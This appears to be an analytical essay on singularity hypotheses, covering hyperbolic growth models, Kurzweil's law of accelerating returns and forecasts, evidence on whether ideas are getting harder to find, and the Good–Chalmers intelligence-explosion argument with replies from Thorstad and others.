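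A better fit to past data can't settle which of these futures to expect, because it doesn't show whether the causes of past growth still operate. Von Foerster's hyperbola matched two thousand years of population data but became inaccurate within four decades. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, applies the same point to output. Higher output led to larger populations until the demographic transition broke that link. This would explain both the long acceleration and the steady growth of income per head in the richest countries over the past 150 years.

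Roodman finds population an incomplete explanation for the pace of new ideas. Population growth in the United States fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per head kept growing at about 1.7% a year. If the supply of people set the pace of ideas, income growth should have slowed too. A rising share of researchers in the population may have hidden the effect, but fitting a curve to world output cannot test that causal claim.

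Those who accept the hyperbola disagree about what comes after it. The Russian scholar Andrey Korotayev reads the singularity date as a turning point, after which the pace of change will gradually slow. Roodman takes the infinity as a sign that the system is unstable and that output could either surge or collapse. In one simulation, Roodman added a stock of natural resources that production uses up. Output took off much as before, then fell to almost nothing as the resources ran down.

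## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil's version of the singularity hypothesis begins with the first living cells and treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution. He stated it in an essay, *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), and then in the book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

According to the law, an evolutionary process speeds up because each stage uses what the previous one produced. DNA recorded which designs had survived, evolution built brains from that record, humans used their brains to make tools, and engineers now use computers to design computers. People also invest more in improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective.

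Kurzweil accepts that any single method, which he calls a paradigm, follows an S-curve and eventually stops producing gains. He argues that growth continues because a new paradigm takes over as the old one flattens. By 2001 this had happened four times in computing, as the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 US census gave way to relays, then vacuum tubes, then transistors, then integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only integrated circuits, the fifth paradigm, and Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019.

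Kurzweil argues that a successor paradigm should always be ready because evolution has almost unlimited resources. Every stage supplies better tools, and a changing environment keeps offering new options. Matter and energy limit computing, but he expected this limit to matter only after this century. His argument gives a reason to think the limit is high, but the law relies on its track record to support the claim that the next paradigm will arrive on time.

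### Where the second exponential comes from

Kurzweil's mathematical model has two main quantities. V is the computing power that a dollar buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to power:

V = aW and dW/dt = bV

Together these give dV/dt = abV, which is ordinary exponential growth with p = 1.

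History looked faster than that. Kurzweil plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 famous calculators and computers from the twentieth century. The doubling time fell from three years (1910 to 1950) to two (1950 to 1966) and then to about one. He therefore added the amount spent on computing, N, which grows exponentially at its own rate g:

dW/dt = bNV, where N = N₀e^(gt)

The growth rate of V is now proportional to N, so it grows exponentially too, and V grows doubly exponentially. Kurzweil's printed solution contains a slip, since it simplifies to an exponential of t², whose growth rate rises only in a straight line. But the equations do lead to doubly exponential growth, and so does the formula that Kurzweil fitted to the machines:

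calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

This gives 0.00001 for 1900 and 2.5 billion for 2000.

The feedback loop between computers and knowledge produces only the first exponential. The second comes from spending, which Kurzweil assumes will keep growing at a fixed rate. If spending levels off, growth slows to an ordinary exponential.

Kurzweil wrote that growth rates "remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large" and that the apparent rupture exists only from the viewpoint of unenhanced humans. He also wrote that technology was reaching the "knee of the curve", where growth becomes explosive. But an exponential curve has no knee, because it looks the same everywhere once rescaled, and any generation can plot it so that a knee appears in its own time. The writer Kevin Kelly similarly objects in *The Singularity Is Always Near* (The Technium) that the singularity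 will always look as if it is about to happen.

### Twenty thousand years and the year 2045

Kurzweil's best-known claim is that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000. He assumes that the rate of progress doubles every decade, which would make it 1,024 times as high after a century. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is about 15,000 years of progress. Counting each decade at the rate it reaches by its end gives about 20,000. Under the same assumption, the twentieth century produced only about 20 years of progress at the 2000 rate.

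The result is very sensitive to the doubling time. If the rate of progress doubled every 20 years instead, this century would bring roughly 900 years of progress. Nobody has a way to measure progress in general. Kurzweil uses the term to mean the rate of "paradigm shift", or how quickly fundamentally new methods arrive, and his main evidence for it is the milestone plots discussed below.

Kurzweil's dates have a firmer basis, an estimate of the brain's computing power. He multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. Ten billion brains, roughly all of humanity, make 2 × 10^26. He expected brain-scale hardware to become cheap by the early 2020s and adequate software to follow by the middle of the decade. By the end of the decade, he expected computers to pass the Turing test by conversing so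 well that a judge cannot tell them from people. MIT Libraries (2011) gives the book's two main dates as 2029 for the reverse engineering of the brain and 2045 for the Singularity.

According to AI Impacts, Kurzweil chose 2045 as the date when hardware would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today, or about 10^35 calculations per second. *Halfway to the Singularity*, a commentary on Kurzweil's forecasts, shows how growth in the world's computing capacity could reach that level. Capacity grew 42-fold between 1986 and 1993, 81-fold in the next seven years and 130-fold in the seven after that. Extending this trend to the mid-2040s gives about 10^35, but this assumes that the acceleration seen over 21 years will continue for almost four more decades.

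The threshold of a billion is also arbitrary. AI Impacts asks why machines of that power should mark the Singularity when Kurzweil expected machines to match humans around 2030. If the law is right, the disruption should begin much sooner, so 2045 makes more sense as a latest date than as a best guess.

### Calculations per dollar up to 2026

By Kurzweil's formula, $1,000 should have bought about 10^16 calculations per second in 2023. *Halfway to the Singularity* reports that even his own data fell short by two orders of magnitude.

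The miss is hard to see on Kurzweil's usual chart because the chart covers about 19 powers of ten, and a hundredfold shortfall takes up only a tenth of its height. A shortfall of that size could therefore go unnoticed in the post *Super Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price*, which adds a 2023 graphics card to the chart and finds that the trend has continued "essentially unabated" since 1900.

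More careful measurements disagree about the speed, though none shows the acceleration that Kurzweil's law predicts. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, estimates that computing per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, doubling every 1.7 years. Kurzweil's formula implies 2.2-fold growth for 2026. AI Impacts' *Recent trend in the cost of computing* found a tenfold gain every four years over the preceding quarter-century, but only every 10 to 16 years for the cheapest hardware in the years up to 2017. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a calculation. Epoch AI, a research institute, points out that the number of bits used for each value strongly affects a chip's measured performance, and manufacturers now sell chips specialised for values with fewer bits.

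If computing power per dollar has grown 1.5-fold a year since 2023, $1,000 buys roughly 3 × 10^14 calculations per second in 2026. That is about 300 times less than the formula gives, or eight years behind schedule. If growth stayed at 1.5-fold a year, the gap would widen, and the computing power of one brain would cost $1,000 around 2036, and that of all humanity around 2093 instead of 2049.

Kurzweil expected three-dimensional circuits, probably built from carbon nanotubes, to follow the flat silicon chip. According to *Moores Law over 125 Years* (2023), an investor's update of the chart, graphics chips instead overtook general-purpose processors and were then overtaken by chips specialised for neural networks. This supports the idea that one S-curve follows another, but these changes have sustained growth without accelerating it.

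### Effective compute

Hardware is only part of the story for AI. Genewein and colleagues multiply three growth rates from roughly the past decade to estimate the growth of effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms run on it:

| Source of growth | Per year | How it could reinforce itself |
|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar | 1.5-fold | Computers help design better chips |
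| Spending on hardware | 2.5-fold | Better AI attracts more investment |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 3-fold | AI helps find better algorithms |

The product is 11.25, which they round down to tenfold a year. Efficiency here means how little computation it takes to reach a given level of performance. Another decade at this pace would multiply effective compute by ten billion.

Algorithms have the most direct feedback loop of the three. An AI system that finds a more efficient algorithm can run more copies of itself on the same chips the next day, and those copies can look for further improvements. Hardware also has a loop, but it runs through factories and takes years. Engineers have designed chips with computers for decades, and the growth rate has stayed about the same, probably because each improvement has taken more research than the last.

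Spending is the weakest loop, because it depends on investors and the size of the economy. If it kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would increase almost 10,000-fold in a decade, while world output has lately taken about two decades to double. Spending growth therefore has to slow. If spending stopped growing, effective compute would grow about 4.5-fold a year.

These figures fit poorly with Kurzweil's explanation of the second exponential. In his equations, higher spending makes computing per dollar improve faster. Investment in AI hardware has risen sharply for a decade, yet the estimate for hardware progress is still 1.5-fold. Multiplying three steady exponentials also gives only a steeper exponential, although Genewein and colleagues think the true rate may be higher than tenfold and rising.

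Kurzweil's forecast looks more accurate when algorithmic progress is included. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computation needed for a fixed AI task falls by a factor of at least four each year, faster than his formula implies for hardware alone. AI may not become more capable at a similar pace. If each further step in ability takes ten times the effective compute of the last, tenfold annual growth in effective compute brings only one step a year.

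### The milestone plots

Computing covers barely more than a century, so to show that acceleration is much older, Kurzweil plots major events from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step is a factor of ten. The points fall close to a straight line, from gaps of billions of years down to the 14 years between the personal computer and the Web.

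Kurzweil knew that critics would suspect his choice of events, so he plotted fifteen lists from different sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar". They all produced much the same line, as did the 28 "canonical milestones" that the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis had compiled by merging thirteen such lists.

In Modis's data, the gap between one milestone and the next is usually around half to three-quarters of the time from the earlier milestone to the present. For instance, the Renaissance is 539 years before 2000 and the industrial revolution is 223 years before it, so the gap is 316 years, or about 59% of 539.

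But the way events are chosen can produce a straight line by itself. Suppose someone picks one event from a million years ago, one from 100,000 years ago, then 10,000, 1,000 and 100. The gaps are 900,000, 90,000, 9,000 and 900 years, which form a straight line on a log-log plot whatever the events were. People who list great events tend to choose this way because they know the recent past in detail and the distant past only in outline. A monk writing in 1500 would probably have produced a similar line leading up to 1500. Using fifteen lists averages out personal quirks, but it doesn't remove the bias towards the recent past, which the list-makers share because they all lived at about the same time.

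Modis raises this objection himself in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025). He recalls someone insisting that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the Internet, and wonders whether anyone will have heard of either in a thousand years. He grants that fading memory could by itself explain the pattern. But he replies that people do not forget events of the highest importance, and that his forecasts depend mostly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, a period too short and well documented for such an event to be forgotten. This reply does not address the possibility that recent milestones are overrated. With so few milestones, wrongly including one recent invention changes the forecast.

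### A hyperbola or an S-curve

If the gap between milestones is proportional to the time remaining before some end date, the trend is a hyperbola, with infinitely many milestones before that date. Kurzweil's own plot thus implies a literal singularity, which he did not believe in. In *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, Korotayev fits a hyperbola to the milestones and asks whether the resulting date could mark the next great threshold in history.

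*Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) offers a mechanism for such a curve. If new things are combinations of existing things, each milestone multiplies the number of possible combinations. In their fit to Modis's list, this makes each milestone come 1.67 times as fast as the one before, which produces a hyperbola.

Bellina and colleagues conclude that a reliable estimate of the date is almost impossible, because it depends so heavily on where the data stop. They get 2058, plus or minus 18 years, from Modis's list, and 2016, plus or minus three, from a similar list by Alexander Panov. The second range has already passed. Earlier analyses of the same two lists had found 2029 and 2027. An error by Bellina and colleagues also shows how sensitive the date is to the data. Modis counts his dates back from 2000, but they treat the same numbers as years before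 2020, which moves the Internet from 1995 to 2015. Correcting this would bring their date forward from 2058 to about 2038.

They also argue that the singularity disappears if milestones arrive one at a time instead of along a smooth curve, and they forecast the next two for 2045 and 2065. But each gap in that forecast is about a third shorter than the one before. If that pattern continued indefinitely, the gaps would still add up to a finite time, and the singularity would move to around 2103 rather than disappear.

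Modis reads the data differently and expects change to slow down. He defines a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. He then assumes that all the milestones are equally important, so the complexity that each adds is simply one divided by the gap that follows it. Complexity measured in this way is the plot of gaps turned upside down. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024), he fits both an exponential and an S-curve to the running total. They match the data about equally well except at the last point, where the exponential is too high, but their forecasts are far apart:

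| Milestone | Exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 29th | 2009 | 2033 |
| 30th | 2015 | 2078 |
| 31st | 2018 | 2146 |
| 32nd | 2020 | 2270 |
| 33rd | 2021 | 2515 |

Modis saw no milestone since the Internet as important as the exponential trend required, and he concluded that the trend had failed. That seems right, because nobody would claim that five events on the scale of nuclear energy occurred between 2009 and 2021.

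The S-curve also proved inaccurate. In the 2025 paper, Modis counts AI as a milestone and dates it to 2023, ten years before the S-curve's forecast and 14 years after the exponential's. One of the lists used in the new analysis came from ChatGPT, though Modis checked and edited it. The last two gaps between milestones are now 45 and 28 years, so by his own measure change was still accelerating when, according to the S-curve, it should have been at its peak. Modis refits the curve, moves the peak to about the present and expects the next milestone around 2050.

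Modis, in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, had argued more generally that every exponential in nature turns out to be an S-curve, and that growth from Kurzweil's "knee" could continue only about tenfold. Computing per dollar, growing 1.5-fold a year, would reach that limit in under six years. Kurzweil placed the knee around 2005, and growth has continued for much longer than that. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) observes that Modis's faith in S-curves deserves the same scrutiny as Kurzweil's faith in exponentials. Growth must level off at some point, but 28 hand-picked milestones can't show when.

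### How the forecasts have turned out

Kurzweil has scored 86% of his earlier predictions as correct, but that figure means little because it counts easy and hard predictions the same. The table compares some of the more ambitious forecasts he gave dates for in his 2001 essay and 2005 book with the situation in late 2026.

| Forecast | Due | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer with the brain's computing power | 2010 | Right, about three years late |
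| The same power for $1,000 | 2020–2023 | Missed by about a hundredfold |
| Computers that read and understand text by themselves | 2010s | Right, slightly late |
| Drugs that let people eat freely without gaining weight | About 2013 | Missed |
| Detailed understanding of every brain region | About 2025 | Missed |
| Effective software models of human intelligence | Mid-2020s | Largely right, by another route |
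| Molecular manufacturing of almost any product | 2020s | No sign of it |
| Computers that pass the Turing test | 2029 | Likely |

Kurzweil's correct predictions are nearly all in computing and AI, while his incorrect ones are mostly in biology and nanotechnology. He expected progress in information technology to carry over to these fields, but a drug still has to go through years of trials however fast computers are. The weight-loss drugs that eventually succeeded work mainly by reducing appetite, so they don't fulfil his forecast either.

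Kurzweil's best forecast came true in a way he did not expect. He thought the most promising way to get human-level software was to scan the brain, eventually with robots the size of blood cells, and copy its design. Developers instead trained neural networks on enormous amounts of text, with very little knowledge of how the brain works. The forecast's success is therefore weaker evidence for his model, though he was right that abundant computing would matter more than most experts then believed.

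Kurzweil has a bet on the Turing test that runs until 2029. His date once seemed wildly optimistic and now looks reasonable or even cautious. Genewein and colleagues list several AI achievements, including a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture in quantum computing and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another language in under two weeks. They still describe human-level general intelligence as yet to be built, perhaps within the next decade.

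In Big Think's *Ray Kurzweil Explains the Coming Singularity*, Kurzweil expected the intelligence of human-machine civilisation to have grown a billionfold by 2045. In Penguin's description of his 2024 sequel, people connect their brains to AI by 2045 and become a million times more intelligent. Even if the two figures measure slightly different things, the predicted increase shrank a thousandfold while the date stayed the same, so the forecast does not depend very closely on the curve behind it.

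## Whether new ideas are getting harder to find

Under Kurzweil's law, each advance makes the next one easier. One of his main examples, the computer chip, is also evidence against this. Chips improved at a steady rate for decades, but chipmakers needed more and more researchers to keep that rate up. If other fields work the same way, progress can keep accelerating only if research effort grows ever faster.

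Economists took up the problem after Jones (1995) compared the growth models of the time with historical data. In those models, as in Kremer's, the growth rate of technology was proportional to the number of people producing ideas. The number of scientists and engineers doing research in the United States had increased more than fivefold since the early 1950s, but growth had not sped up.

### Jones's equation

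In the notation of Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Jones's equation is

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant for how productive each one is. The exponent λ, normally between 0 and 1, captures losses from working in parallel, since teams duplicate each other's discoveries and spend time coordinating. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make only twice as much progress. The exponent β captures how quickly ideas become harder to find, as they do when people take the easy ones first. Dividing both sides by A shows its effect:

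growth rate of A = δL^λ / A^β

If β is above 0, the same number of researchers achieves smaller percentage gains as technology improves. In Kremer's simplest model, λ is 1 and β is 0.

With a constant number of researchers, the equation reduces to the basic growth law dA/dt = kA^p, with p = 1 − β. Any β above 0 puts p below 1, so the growth rate falls as the technology improves. Suppose a technology starts out improving by 2% a year. If β is 1, it gains the same absolute amount every year, and its growth rate halves to 1% after 50 years. If β is 3, the rate falls to 0.5% over the same period.

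For technology to grow at a constant percentage rate, L^λ has to rise as fast as A^β. If the number of researchers grows at a rate n, technology eventually grows at a rate λn/β. With λ = 1 and β = 3, sustaining 1% growth takes 3% more researchers every year. On this account, past exponential growth required exponentially more researchers.

A one-off increase in the share of people doing research therefore raises growth only temporarily, though the effect can last a very long time. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, considers an increase that lifts growth from 1% to 2%. Half of the extra growth is gone after 14 years if β is 3, and after 203 years if β is 0.2.

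### Eighteen times the researchers

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues tested whether β is above 0. They defined research productivity as a technology's percentage growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers working on it. They calculated that number by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. If ideas were not getting harder to find, research productivity would stay constant.

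"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" reports that research productivity fell in almost every area it covers. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but by 2014 each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The table gives the paper's main results, with β as Jones reports it. The last column follows from the equation if λ is 1.

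| Technology | Growth per year | Rise in research effort | β | Researchers needed after one doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density, 1971–2014 | 35% | 18-fold | 0.2 | 1.15 times as many |
| US productivity since the 1930s | About 1%, slowing | 20-fold | 3 | 8 times as many |
| Major US crop yields, 1969–2009 | 1.5% | 6- to 24-fold | 6 to 7 (corn, soybeans) | 64 to 128 times as many |

Chips are the best-known example of ideas getting harder to find, yet they have the lowest β. Research productivity in chips fell by about 7% a year because chip density doubled some 22 times in 43 years, and each doubling was only slightly harder than the last. If the number of researchers had not grown after 1971, density would have risen about a thousandfold by 2014 instead of about three-millionfold.

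In medicine, Bloom and his coauthors compared the years of life saved from cancer and heart disease with the number of clinical trials and publications, and again found falling research productivity. For the US economy as a whole, research productivity halved about every 13 years. The blog Nintil mentions a follow-up by Boeing and Hünermund that found the same pattern outside the United States.

### Two objections to the measure

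Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions why a constant percentage gain should be the benchmark. The objection is reasonable for chips, where research productivity has risen in absolute terms: an engineer in 2014 added about 165,000 times as many transistors to a chip each year as one in 1971. But it doesn't hold for the economy as a whole, where a β of 3 implies that even absolute gains get harder. If productivity rises by a constant amount each year, as Philippon found, 20 times as many researchers now produce a yearly gain of roughly the same size.

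The more serious objection is that Bloom and colleagues observed only growth, not ideas. A better seed, for example, raises yields only if farmers buy it. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) used 45 years of data on US firms' patents to examine separately how research leads to ideas and how ideas lead to growth. Patents per unit of research input had risen, while firms' average growth, after allowing for their patents, had fallen.

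According to Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, the average firm's ratio of patents to research spending has risen 50% since 1977, though the ratio varies too much between firms to be sure of the increase. Breakthrough patents, defined as those whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, have tripled per research dollar. The essay attributes slower productivity growth to markets, in which less productive firms have gained ground on more productive ones.

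This makes the figure for the whole economy much less certain, because poor competition could produce the same numbers as a shortage of ideas. Patents are also an imperfect measure of ideas. A firm can learn to file more of them for the same research, and the breakthrough test detects influential wording, which may not come with a better product. Poor competition doesn't explain the chip results well, though. Engineers can count transistors directly, and customers bought the denser chips, but each doubling still took far more research.

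### Counting inventions and citations

An older argument for decline relies on counting inventions. In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005), Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US naval research centre, took a list of 7,200 important events in the history of science and technology and divided the number in each period by world population. The rate peaked in 1873. He fitted a curve with a ceiling, estimated that technology had already reached 85% of its "economic limit", and projected that it would reach 90% in 2018 and 95% in 2038.

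Bailey (2005), in *Creative Accounting*, calls the list subjective. Its compilers may also have missed recent inventions whose importance was not yet obvious. The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* cites a 2012 comparison in which Huebner's index correlated strongly (0.865) with the one in Charles Murray's *Human Accomplishment*. The pattern therefore doesn't just reflect one compiler's taste, although historians may share the same blind spots.

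Huebner's second measure, US patents per head, peaked in 1915 and had halved by 1985. Bailey points out that it had recovered to 75% of the peak by 1999, which does not look much like technology approaching a limit. Changes in patent law also distort this series.

The bigger problem is that Huebner divides by world population. Nova (2005), in *A dark age of Innovation?*, quotes his figure of seven important developments per billion people a year, the same as in 1600. Given the populations at the time, that rate means about four developments a year in 1600 and 45 in 2005. Because people share ideas, the total matters more for growth than the number per head. Huebner's count still supports the narrower claim that progress per researcher has fallen, since a far larger share of people now work in research.

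Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, analyzed citations in 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. Their disruption score runs from −1 to 1. A paper scores high if later authors cite it without citing the work it built on, which suggests it made that work obsolete, and low if they cite both. The average score fell by more than 90% for papers between 1945 and 2010 and by roughly 80% or more for patents between 1980 and 2010.

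Holst and colleagues (2024) traced much of this decline to faulty records. If a database lists no references for a paper, it can't count later citations to that paper's sources, so the paper automatically scores 1. Such records are more common for older papers. Park and colleagues replied that a substantial decline remains when these records are excluded. Reference lists have also grown longer, which tends to lower the score whatever a paper contains. The number of highly disruptive works per year stayed about the same, so the falling average mostly reflects growth in the number of ordinary papers. Like Huebner's count, this suggests that more researchers are producing a similar number of breakthroughs, but citations are a poor way to measure how much harder each breakthrough has become.

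### Where more research effort could come from

If ideas do get harder to find, rich countries have been relying on sources of growth that cannot last. Jones divides the roughly 2% annual growth in US income per head since 1950 into its sources. Longer schooling contributed 0.5 percentage points, a rising share of researchers 0.7, better use of people's talents 0.3, and a rising share of people in work 0.2. All of these must level off eventually. Only the remaining 0.3 points, which come from population growth, could continue indefinitely.

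Research employment in the rich countries of the OECD grew by 4.1% a year from 1981 to 2003, but by 2.8% a year from 2003 to 2018. With China and Russia included, growth slowed only slightly, from 3.2% to 3.0%. If the number of researchers eventually shrinks along with the population, technology approaches a ceiling. For example, if β is 3, technology is growing by 1% a year, and the number of researchers starts to fall by 1% a year, technology will never get more than 59% better than it was when the decline began.

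Many more scientists could come from poorer countries and from groups that rarely get the chance to do research. Fewer than 10 million of the world's more than 7 billion people work as researchers. But Jones estimates that even seven times as many researchers would raise income per person by only 91% in the long run, because each further gain is much harder to achieve.

Progress can still accelerate while productivity per researcher falls, if research effort grows quickly enough. In Kremer's pre-industrial example, where each doubling of technology supported eight times as many people, L grows as A³ and the growth exponent p becomes 1 + 3λ − β. With λ = 1, growth is faster than exponential whenever β is below 3. *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”* argues that, over history in general, people have become both more numerous and better at finding ideas, and that this has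 usually outweighed the growing difficulty. The good evidence for that covers only the period from about 1500 to the mid-twentieth century.

All these studies, though, measure human research effort. With λ at 1 and β at 3, productivity growth of 10% a year would require research effort to grow by 30% a year, ten times as fast as research employment has grown recently. The human research workforce could not keep growing at that rate, but AI labour might, and Jones treats AI as a possible way out of the slowdown.

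There is little direct evidence yet on whether AI has changed research productivity outside AI. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024) reported that scientists at a materials company discovered 44% more materials with an AI tool, but in 2025 MIT, where its author had been a doctoral student, announced that it had no confidence in the data. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao et al., 2026) examined 41 million papers and found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not. However, the most productive scientists may have adopted AI first, and most of the period studied came before today's systems. The range of topics also narrowed by about 5%, so the threefold difference in papers probably overstates the gain in new ideas.

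Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that any speed-up is likely to arrive late because research is a chain of tasks, and the slowest ones limit overall progress. Computers already invert matrices very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix is worth inverting. Jones expects growth to accelerate only once machines can do the vast majority of these slow tasks.

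## The argument for an intelligence explosion

If AI could do research, progress would no longer depend on the number of people available to do it. In the best-known argument for a singularity, such machines also work on AI itself, so that each generation designs the next. The statistician I. J. Good made this argument in the 1960s, and later versions are mostly attempts to fix its flaws.

### Good's argument

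Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, needed only two sentences. Split into steps, they amount to this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself.
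4. Those machines could do the same, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

Step 3 works because people designed the first such machine. If it is better at design than they are, it should be able to design a better machine than they did.

Good also had to explain why anyone would build the first ultraintelligent machine. B. V. Bowden had said on British television that building a machine with a man's intelligence was pointless, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary human intelligence would not be worth the money, but he thought it "fairly probable" that one costing twice as much would be ultraintelligent. He gave no reason for that figure. If an ultraintelligent machine cost a thousand times as much instead, the explosion might be delayed for a long time.

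Good called this machine the last invention that people would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers often omit that condition when they quote him. He correctly predicted the method, a huge artificial neural network that learned from reinforcement, though he imagined tiny radio transmitters linking the neurons.

The fourth step is the weak one. Suppose the first machine is 10% more intelligent than its designers, the second is 5% more intelligent than the first, and so on, with the gain halving each time. Every machine designs a better one, but none is ever more than about 21% more intelligent than the original designers. An explosion requires gains that do not shrink like this.

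### Chalmers's version

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, separates the stages that Good ran together. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for superintelligence. His premises are:

1. There will be AI within centuries.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades.

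Each premise includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a loss of interest or a deliberate ban. Chalmers thought the most likely defeaters were motivational, meaning that people or the machines themselves might choose not to build the next generation.

In support of the first premise, Chalmers argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers who have foresight should be able to do it faster. He also argues that the brain is a machine, which a computer could in principle emulate. But he wrote in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him.

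The second premise depends on the method that produces AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction is not extendible, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation isn't clearly extendible either, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning is extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. It is also the method the AI industry has used, which makes this premise look stronger now than it did in 2010. A critic could claim that intelligence peaks at the human level, or that people can create systems up to that level but no further. Chalmers finds both unlikely, because it would be odd if evolution had happened to reach the limit.

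The third premise is Good's step 4, and Chalmers supports it with what he calls the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Let I₀ be the intelligence of the human designers, I₁ that of the best machine they can build, and I₂ that of the best machine which that machine can build. The thesis then implies

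I₂/I₁ ≥ I₁/I₀

If the first machine is 10% more intelligent than its designers, the second is at least 10% more intelligent than the first, and the same holds for every later generation. After 49 generations, intelligence has grown more than a hundredfold. The thesis only has to hold for one kind of machine, over enough generations to reach superintelligence. It doesn't specify how long a generation takes, which determines whether growth accelerates over time.

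Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis by observing that a fairly small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to a large difference in what they designed, "a computer and nothing of importance". Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that gains would stay proportional over many generations. Using Turing as the example also confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of his contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer. These criticisms leave the thesis with almost no direct support, although they don't show that it is false.

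### Does intelligence have to be one quantity?

Chalmers's inequality treats intelligence as measurable, like length. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarises the doubts of the AI researcher Toby Walsh, who objects that the result depends on the scale. Intelligence that doubles with every generation goes 1, 2, 4, 8 on one scale but 0, 1, 2, 3 on a logarithmic scale, which is steady progress rather than an explosion. Chalmers concedes that for any measure on which his argument works, there is almost certainly another on which it fails. Some critics go further and deny that intelligence is a single thing, particularly one that applies to both people and machines.

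Chalmers replies that the argument doesn't need the word "intelligence". It needs only a capacity that amplifies itself, so that systems with more of it can build systems with even more. His example is programming, and the ability to do AI research is an even more obvious candidate. For the explosion to matter, large enough gains in that capacity must also bring gains in something people care about, such as the ability to do science or wage war. The link can be indirect, since an AI researcher with no talent for diplomacy might still be able to build a machine that has it.

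This answers the critics who reject general intelligence, and it replaces a vague quantity with measurable ones, such as how much computation a given level of performance takes. But Chalmers still has to assume proportionality, now for AI research instead of intelligence. He also admits that other abilities may not follow. A link with scientific ability is more plausible than one with wisdom or happiness.

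Walsh also asks why the human level should be a critical threshold. The human level matters because people currently do AI research, and once machines can do it as well, the self-improvement loop can run without people. Chalmers allows that the loop could in principle start with a system well below the human level, as long as it was good at improving itself.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad is willing to assume that general intelligence exists and that machines may approach the human level, but he doubts the growth that is supposed to follow.

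His main objection is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where each catch takes longer than the last. For example, the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Machines would face this difficulty too, because it comes from the shrinking supply of ideas rather than from the researcher. Even a slight increase in difficulty would compound over many rounds of self-improvement.

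The best reply is that the number of researchers would grow as well. The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson make this argument in *Rebooting the singularity* (2025), which they wrote partly in answer to Thorstad. They assume that the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to effective compute, so better algorithms allow the same chips to run more of them. Suppose each doubling of AI software efficiency takes 1.5 times as much research as the last. Each doubling also doubles the number of AI researchers, so the next one takes a quarter less time, and progress accelerates even though ideas have become harder to find. If each doubling took three times as much research as the last, the next one would take 50% longer, and progress would slow.

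Whether the loop accelerates or fades is an empirical question, and the evidence is imprecise. The loop accelerates if each doubling of total research effort produces more than one doubling of software efficiency, and fades if it produces less than one. For software that solves linear programming problems, one estimate that Kirk-Giannini and Davidson use has a 90% range of 0.82 to 2.42 doublings, which includes both cases.

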